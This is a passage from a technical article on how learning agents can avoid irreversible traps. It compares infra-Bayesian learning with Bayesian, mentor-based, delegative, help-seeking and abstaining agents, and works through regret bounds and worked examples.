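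The size of the catastrophe also matters. If it were −100 instead of −1000, the threshold would be 40 percent, and each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world would lose 0.6 instead of 9.6. The Bayesian with the wrong prior would pull the arm about 63 times on average in 100 rounds and lose about 38. Unnecessary caution in a safe world loses nearly 40, so the two mistakes would be about equally bad.

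### The price in safe worlds

When 1 percent of worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the worse arm 99 times and the better arm once, while the Bayesian agent typically pulls the worse arm once.

The Bayesian agent also does better on average, and the average, unlike the median, includes the rare disasters that are the reason for caution. Its regret is about 600 in a risky world, and 1 percent of worlds are risky, so they add about 6 to its average regret. That brings the average to roughly 7, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The observed catastrophe rate of 0.015 probably represents only three runs out of 200, because all the rates are multiples of 0.005.

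Aryal and colleagues attribute this loss to maintaining Knightian uncertainty in a relatively safe setting. They compare the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian that is wrongly optimistic, but report no results for a wrongly pessimistic one that gives "risky" a probability of 99 percent when almost every world is safe. The pessimistic Bayesian would choose practically the same arms as the infra-Bayesian agent and have about the same regret.

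### A catastrophe that does not last

A catastrophe doesn't change the rewards the arms give afterward, so an agent that has lost 1000 can use what it learned for the rest of the run. If the catastrophe were irreversible, the agent would learn which arm was trapped only when it was too late to benefit.

The comparison changes in longer runs. In a risky world, the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls the trapped arm about 100 times on average before the first catastrophe and then stops, so its expected regret levels off near 960. In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent adds 0.4 to its regret every round. It never discovers that the world is safe, because it pulls only the worse arm, which behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. After about 2,400 rounds, its regret matches the Bayesian's expected regret in a risky world and keeps growing.

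Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, growing in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorems about infra-Bayesian regret, which use a lower benchmark. A law that covers both safe and risky worlds guarantees an average reward of only about 0.3 per round over a long run, and the agent earns that much.

The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the true world is missing from the agent's hypotheses, although Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with that problem. Every world in the trap bandit is among those hypotheses, and the Bayesian agent's only error is in the prior probabilities it assigns to them.

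Worst-case reasoning protects the infra-Bayesian agent only against dangers that its hypotheses allow. Suppose the simulator were changed so that the trap was on the arm that pays 0.3, which none of the agent's hypotheses allows. The agent would still expect the danger to be on the better arm, so it would settle on the worse arm and keep pulling it until a catastrophe happened. Over 100 rounds, this would happen in about six runs out of ten, nearly the same rate as for the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior.

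Testing an irreversible catastrophe would require a program that can represent lasting changes of state. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step decisions under Knightian uncertainty as a priority for future work, and they also want to extend the program to larger sets of hypotheses and to continuous states. They say some of their planned work is under way. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner, published in October 2026, also works only for bandits. In a post about it, Pathak describes bandits as a stepping stone to robust versions of more complex problems.

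## What further help or assumptions would let an agent cope with traps?

An agent that learns by trial and error discovers a trap only when it is too late, so it needs another source of information. It can rely on its prior, explore only where exploring is safe, or ask a mentor who already knows what to avoid. Most work on these ideas uses exact models rather than infra-Bayesian laws.

### Doing well on average

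If the hypotheses contain traps, an agent usually can't make its regret vanish under every hypothesis. Kosoy considers near-Bayes-optimality the natural standard in that case. An agent meets it by earning, on average over the prior, almost as much as any policy could. In the three-door example, an agent can meet this standard and still open the wrong door.

In a 2018 online discussion, another researcher proposed giving up on vanishing regret and maximizing expected utility instead. Kosoy was reluctant at first, answering that a Bayes-optimal agent can do very badly in the world it actually inhabits. For example, if its prior makes it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell, it never raises that arm and never learns otherwise.

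A near-Bayes-optimal policy is also hard to compute. Suppose the hypotheses are deterministic and the agent always sees the current state. Each observation rules out some hypotheses, and the agent's knowledge is the set that remains. With forty hypotheses, there are about a trillion possible sets. The best next action can depend on which set the agent has reached and on what it would do in every set it might reach later.

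With two or three hypotheses, a computer can check every case, but the planning problem becomes NP-hard as the numbers of hypotheses and states grow. Without traps, the agent can avoid most of this planning by using Thompson sampling, which draws a new hypothesis from time to time. This works because each mistake loses a limited amount of reward, whereas one badly chosen test can do permanent damage when there are traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for algorithms that guarantee some fraction of the best possible average reward, but doesn't provide one.

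### An agent that studies its own prior

Kosoy has sketched a "metacognitive" agent that learns at two levels and treats its prior as an unfamiliar computer program. The agent can't find the best plan for the prior, but it can easily compute what the prior predicts after any imagined history.

1. In simulation, it learns partial laws about what the prior predicts. For example, a law might state that a small finite-state machine marks certain actions as safe, and that these actions never cause a long-term loss. Mistakes in simulation cost only computing time.
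2. In the real world, it follows a policy that does well under those laws, and balances exploration against reward as an ordinary learner does.

A spacecraft's controller could simulate thousands of missions under its prior and find that gentle maneuvers never lose the craft in them. It could repeat the simulations with an updated prior as real observations come in. If a useful law becomes available only late in the mission, the controller can still use it.

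The partial laws in this design describe the prior's predictions, but the prior still consists of exact environments. If all those environments are wrong about a trap, the simulations will be wrong about it too. Simulation can't add information that the prior lacks. At the three doors, it would show only that A is good in some simulated environments and B in others.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds the assumption that running most programs has no irreversible side effects. Kosoy has not yet proved a guarantee for an agent that relies on this assumption.

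### Environments that give warning

In the 2018 discussion, Kosoy also asked what kind of environment would let a learner find out about each trap before reaching it. The proposal involves a sequence of learners A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the last. Kosoy's example is evolution, followed by humanity as a whole, followed by an individual person or small group. The environment is favorable if it meets these conditions:

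- A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀.
- If A₀ runs for a time T₀, with ε₀T₀ much smaller than 1, and A₁ then takes over with everything A₀ observed, A₁ falls into traps at a small rate ε₁.
- The same holds when A₂ takes over from A₁, and for every later learner.

For example, if ε₀ is one in a million per round and T₀ is 10,000 rounds, the first stage has at most a 1 percent chance of ending in a trap. The learners can also be successive stages in the life of a single agent.

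The other researcher doubted that the real world is like this, because nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. An agent that acts on randomly drawn hypotheses would start a war 5 percent of the time if it gave a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that war is beneficial. Kosoy replied that people already know from earlier experience that nuclear war is a bad idea, and that the proposal was meant to describe environments in which an agent reliably gains such knowledge in time. The researcher found this line of research interesting but would not consider an algorithm safe if it could handle only such environments.

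Kosoy raised two further difficulties. First, the assumption may be empty. For any learnable class of environments, A₀ could be the algorithm that learns the class, so the assumption has content only if something limits A₀, such as its computing power. Second, whether something counts as a trap depends on how the agent divides its uncertainty into hypotheses. The heaven-and-hell pair contains a trap if the two environments are separate hypotheses. But if a fair coin inside a single environment decides which action leads to heaven, no policy has an expected value above 0.5, so either action has zero regret.

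The two researchers also discussed features of the physical world that might justify some optimism. Physical laws are the same everywhere, and the effects of most actions stay local and fade. Kosoy summarized several of these features by saying that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody optimizes too hard. A very capable agent is the most likely to break that condition.

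A later idea of Kosoy's, the *expanding safety envelope*, is more concrete. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions known to be safe in each state. The agent starts with the actions that are safe under every hypothesis and learns from them. This may rule out some hypotheses. More actions are then safe under all the remaining hypotheses, and the agent explores those actions next. For example, a controller might begin with gentle maneuvers, learn how the craft responds, and conclude that stronger ones are safe too.

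Under suitable conditions, a computer can efficiently check whether this process will find enough safe actions, but Kosoy reports that deciding whether an arbitrary prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard. The process can't start at the three doors because every door leads to a long-term loss under at least one hypothesis. Even C loses 0.4. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that with a rich prior the agent can discover new safe actions only approximately. Kosoy lists regret bounds for the method as an open question.

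### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that combines worst-case choice with a mentor. It has a countable list of exact world models and another of models of the mentor. In each round it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities of all its models by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable world models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β.
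3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over these models. Call this worst-case reward Y.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and computes the reward X of acting like that mentor in that world.
5. It draws a random positive number Z. If X exceeds Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows the policy from step 3.

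Suppose such an agent faces the three doors and gives a probability of 0.9 to the model in which A is good. With β = 0.8, it considers only that model, and its pessimistic policy is to open A. With β = 0.95, it must consider both models, and its policy is to take door C.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent learns to favor the better action.

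Their safety theorem applies to any event E that has never happened before and that the agent's models can recognize. The agent probably never causes E for the first time unless the mentor chooses the action. The proof uses a "doomsday copy" of the true world, which behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

1. Until E happens, the true world and its doomsday copy make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them.
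2. If β is close enough to 1, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers.
3. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case reward of 0. The agent prefers any option with a positive worst case, and asks the mentor if there is none.

The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the doomsday copy. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 for this bound to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1 percent. The designer doesn't have to list the disasters, or even know how to describe them. But the agent is equally reluctant to cause harmless or useful events for the first time.

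The guarantee about matching the mentor is weaker than it may sound, because it compares the two policies from the agent's current position. Suppose a mentor knows which door is good, but the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to open A or B. If β = 0.95 and Z is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks only 10 percent of the time and otherwise goes through door C, which it can't leave. The theorem still holds because the mentor could do no better from there. A higher β would prevent this if combined with a richer list that included models in which each door leads to a reward of 0 forever. Every door would then have a worst case of 0, so the agent would have to ask.

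Steps 2 and 3 resemble infra-Bayesian choice, since the agent maximizes its worst case over a set. However, the set consists of exact models, and the proofs require the true world to be somewhere on the agent's full list of models. If the true world is missing, its doomsday copy may be missing too, and the trap may be harmless in every model the agent considers.

The two agents also learn differently. The models that Cohen and Hutter's agent considers eventually predict correctly what will happen under its own policy, so its pessimism about familiar behavior fades, whereas an infra-Bayesian law can leave a question unresolved forever. Unlike an infra-Bayesian agent, Cohen and Hutter's agent also keeps no record of what it would have earned after other observations. It applies Bayes' rule and then picks the worst case again, a procedure that can lose reward in the coin game with COPY and REVERSE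 HEADS.

The agent is an idealization. No computer could run it with the very large lists that would make the assumption about the true world plausible. The results also give no rate of learning.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning derives an explicit rate for a similar arrangement. The agent has N hypotheses, each pairing an exact Markov decision process with an exact policy for the advisor, and one of these pairs must be true. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term reward, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability above some ε, but can otherwise be mediocre.

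The agent picks its policies by Thompson sampling and drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor, which acts in its place.

At the three doors, the agent would delegate in the first round, because the advisor would open the good door, which is A under one hypothesis and B under the other. The agent's regret would then be zero under both hypotheses.

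In general, the regret is at most proportional to N^1.5·(1 − γ)^(1/4), with further factors for the number of actions, ε and the cost of recoverable mistakes. This bound shrinks slowly as the planning horizon grows. With N = 10 hypotheses, and ignoring the other factors, it falls below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds ten billion rounds. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many.

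### Learning from similar situations

A list of exact hypotheses is unrealistic for most tasks, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* replaces the prior over worlds with an assumption about similarity. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let π be the mentor's policy. The assumption, called *local generalization*, is that for any two situations x and x′,

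|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·(distance between x and x′).

The mentor's choice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1-millimeter spot.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many narrow slices, and the safe action varies arbitrarily from one slice to the next. A wrong action is only slightly dangerous because the slices are narrow, but the agent has to guess in every slice it hasn't asked about. If it asks in a vanishing share of rounds, there can be more slices than questions, and the small risks can add up to near-certain catastrophe.

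The paper therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. In technical terms, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of decisions a class can fit. The agent then works as follows:

1. It predicts the mentor's action using the policies in the class, giving less weight to those that have been wrong.
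2. It looks for a similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks and does what the mentor would do.
3. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions.

The similarity check keeps the harm from each mistake small, and the predictions make mistakes rare. As the number of rounds T grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, and so does the total risk of catastrophe it adds beyond the mentor's.

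*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a changing world, with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Local generalization now means that taking the mentor's action from a similar state gives almost the same next-state probabilities as taking the mentor's action for the current state. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts separately, so it is nearly T if the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell. This comparison is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's.

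For states with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and factors that describe the problem. An illustration with n = 1 and 100 million rounds shows where this comes from. Ignoring the same factors, the agent makes about 100 mistakes without asking. Each adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance that it ends up somewhere worse than the mentor would, so the total is about 1 percent. Even if such an outcome wiped out all later reward, the expected loss would be about a million rounds' worth of reward, or 0.01 per round.

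The rate gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions, n, grows. The bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 10,000 rounds when n = 1, but only after about 10²² rounds when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still unsolved.

The agent doesn't need a model of the world, but realizability is now assumed of the mentor, whose exact policy must belong to the known class. This is an improvement if the mentor's decisions are easier to describe than everything they affect, but less so if the mentor is a person whose judgment no manageable class captures exactly.

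### A safe option instead of a mentor

A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can instead abstain in any round for a reward of 0. If it commits to acting, its reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit, so the rewards can't be scaled to [0,1]. Liaw and Plaut assume that similar inputs give similar rewards and that committing gives a positive reward for at least one known, familiar input.

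The agent abstains whenever the input is farther than about ln T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, that distance is about 14. If the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single mistake within that range loses at most about 14 times the best possible reward for one round. The agent divides the range into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret goes to zero.

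Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every input is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret, because the agent has no safe place to experiment.

They acknowledge that the model doesn't include true traps. A loss of a million is ruinous over a million rounds but negligible over a trillion, whereas a trap's damage never becomes negligible.

### Partial models and mentors together

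The table compares these proposals with infra-Bayesian learning.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Exact model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian learning | The list contains a useful true law; the main theorems exclude traps | Average reward at least approaches the value of the best true law | No |
| Near-Bayes-optimal planning | A trustworthy prior and enough computing power | Nearly the best average reward over the prior | Yes, if the average is to be informative about the real world |
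| Metacognitive agent | The agent can safely simulate its prior | None proved | Yes, in the prior; its beliefs about the prior's predictions are partial |
| Favorable environment | Each learner inherits enough knowledge to avoid most traps | None proved | Not specified |
| Expanding safety envelope | Known safe actions reveal further safe actions | None proved | Yes, at least approximately |
| Pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter | A mentor who avoids disasters | Eventually matches the mentor from its current situation; rarely causes new kinds of events by itself | Yes |
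| Delegative agent of Kosoy | An advisor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Regret goes to zero like (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Yes, of both the world and the advisor |
| Help-seeking agent of Plaut and colleagues | The mentor's actions carry over to similar states | Average regret against the mentor goes to zero like T^(−1/(2n+2)) | Not of the world, but the known class must contain the mentor's policy |
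| Abstaining agent of Liaw and Plaut | A safe way to do nothing; similar inputs give similar rewards | Average regret goes to zero, but true traps are not covered | No |

Nobody appears to have proved a guarantee for an agent that combines partial models with a mentor. Kosoy has remarked that infra-Bayesian learning and the pessimistic agent both plan for the worst case, so it might be possible to merge them. The metacognitive agent applies partial laws to traps, but it has no mentor.

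A small example shows that the combination can work. Each of the two mirror-image laws described earlier guarantees 0.6 from one arm as long as the other is untouched. Without help, the agent's regret is at least 0.3 under one of them. If each law also includes the assumption that the mentor always pulls the guaranteed arm, the agent can let the mentor act once and copy that choice forever. It then earns at least 0.6 per round and has no regret under either law, even though both laws still leave most of the world undescribed.

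The example depends on how precisely the laws describe the mentor. If they guarantee only that the mentor picks the right arm with probability at least 0.9, Murphy can make the mentor spring the trap with probability 0.1, and the regret of this plan rises to 0.06. If they don't limit the mentor's errors, Murphy can make the mentor choose by a coin toss under both laws, and the agent's regret is again at least 0.3 under one of them.
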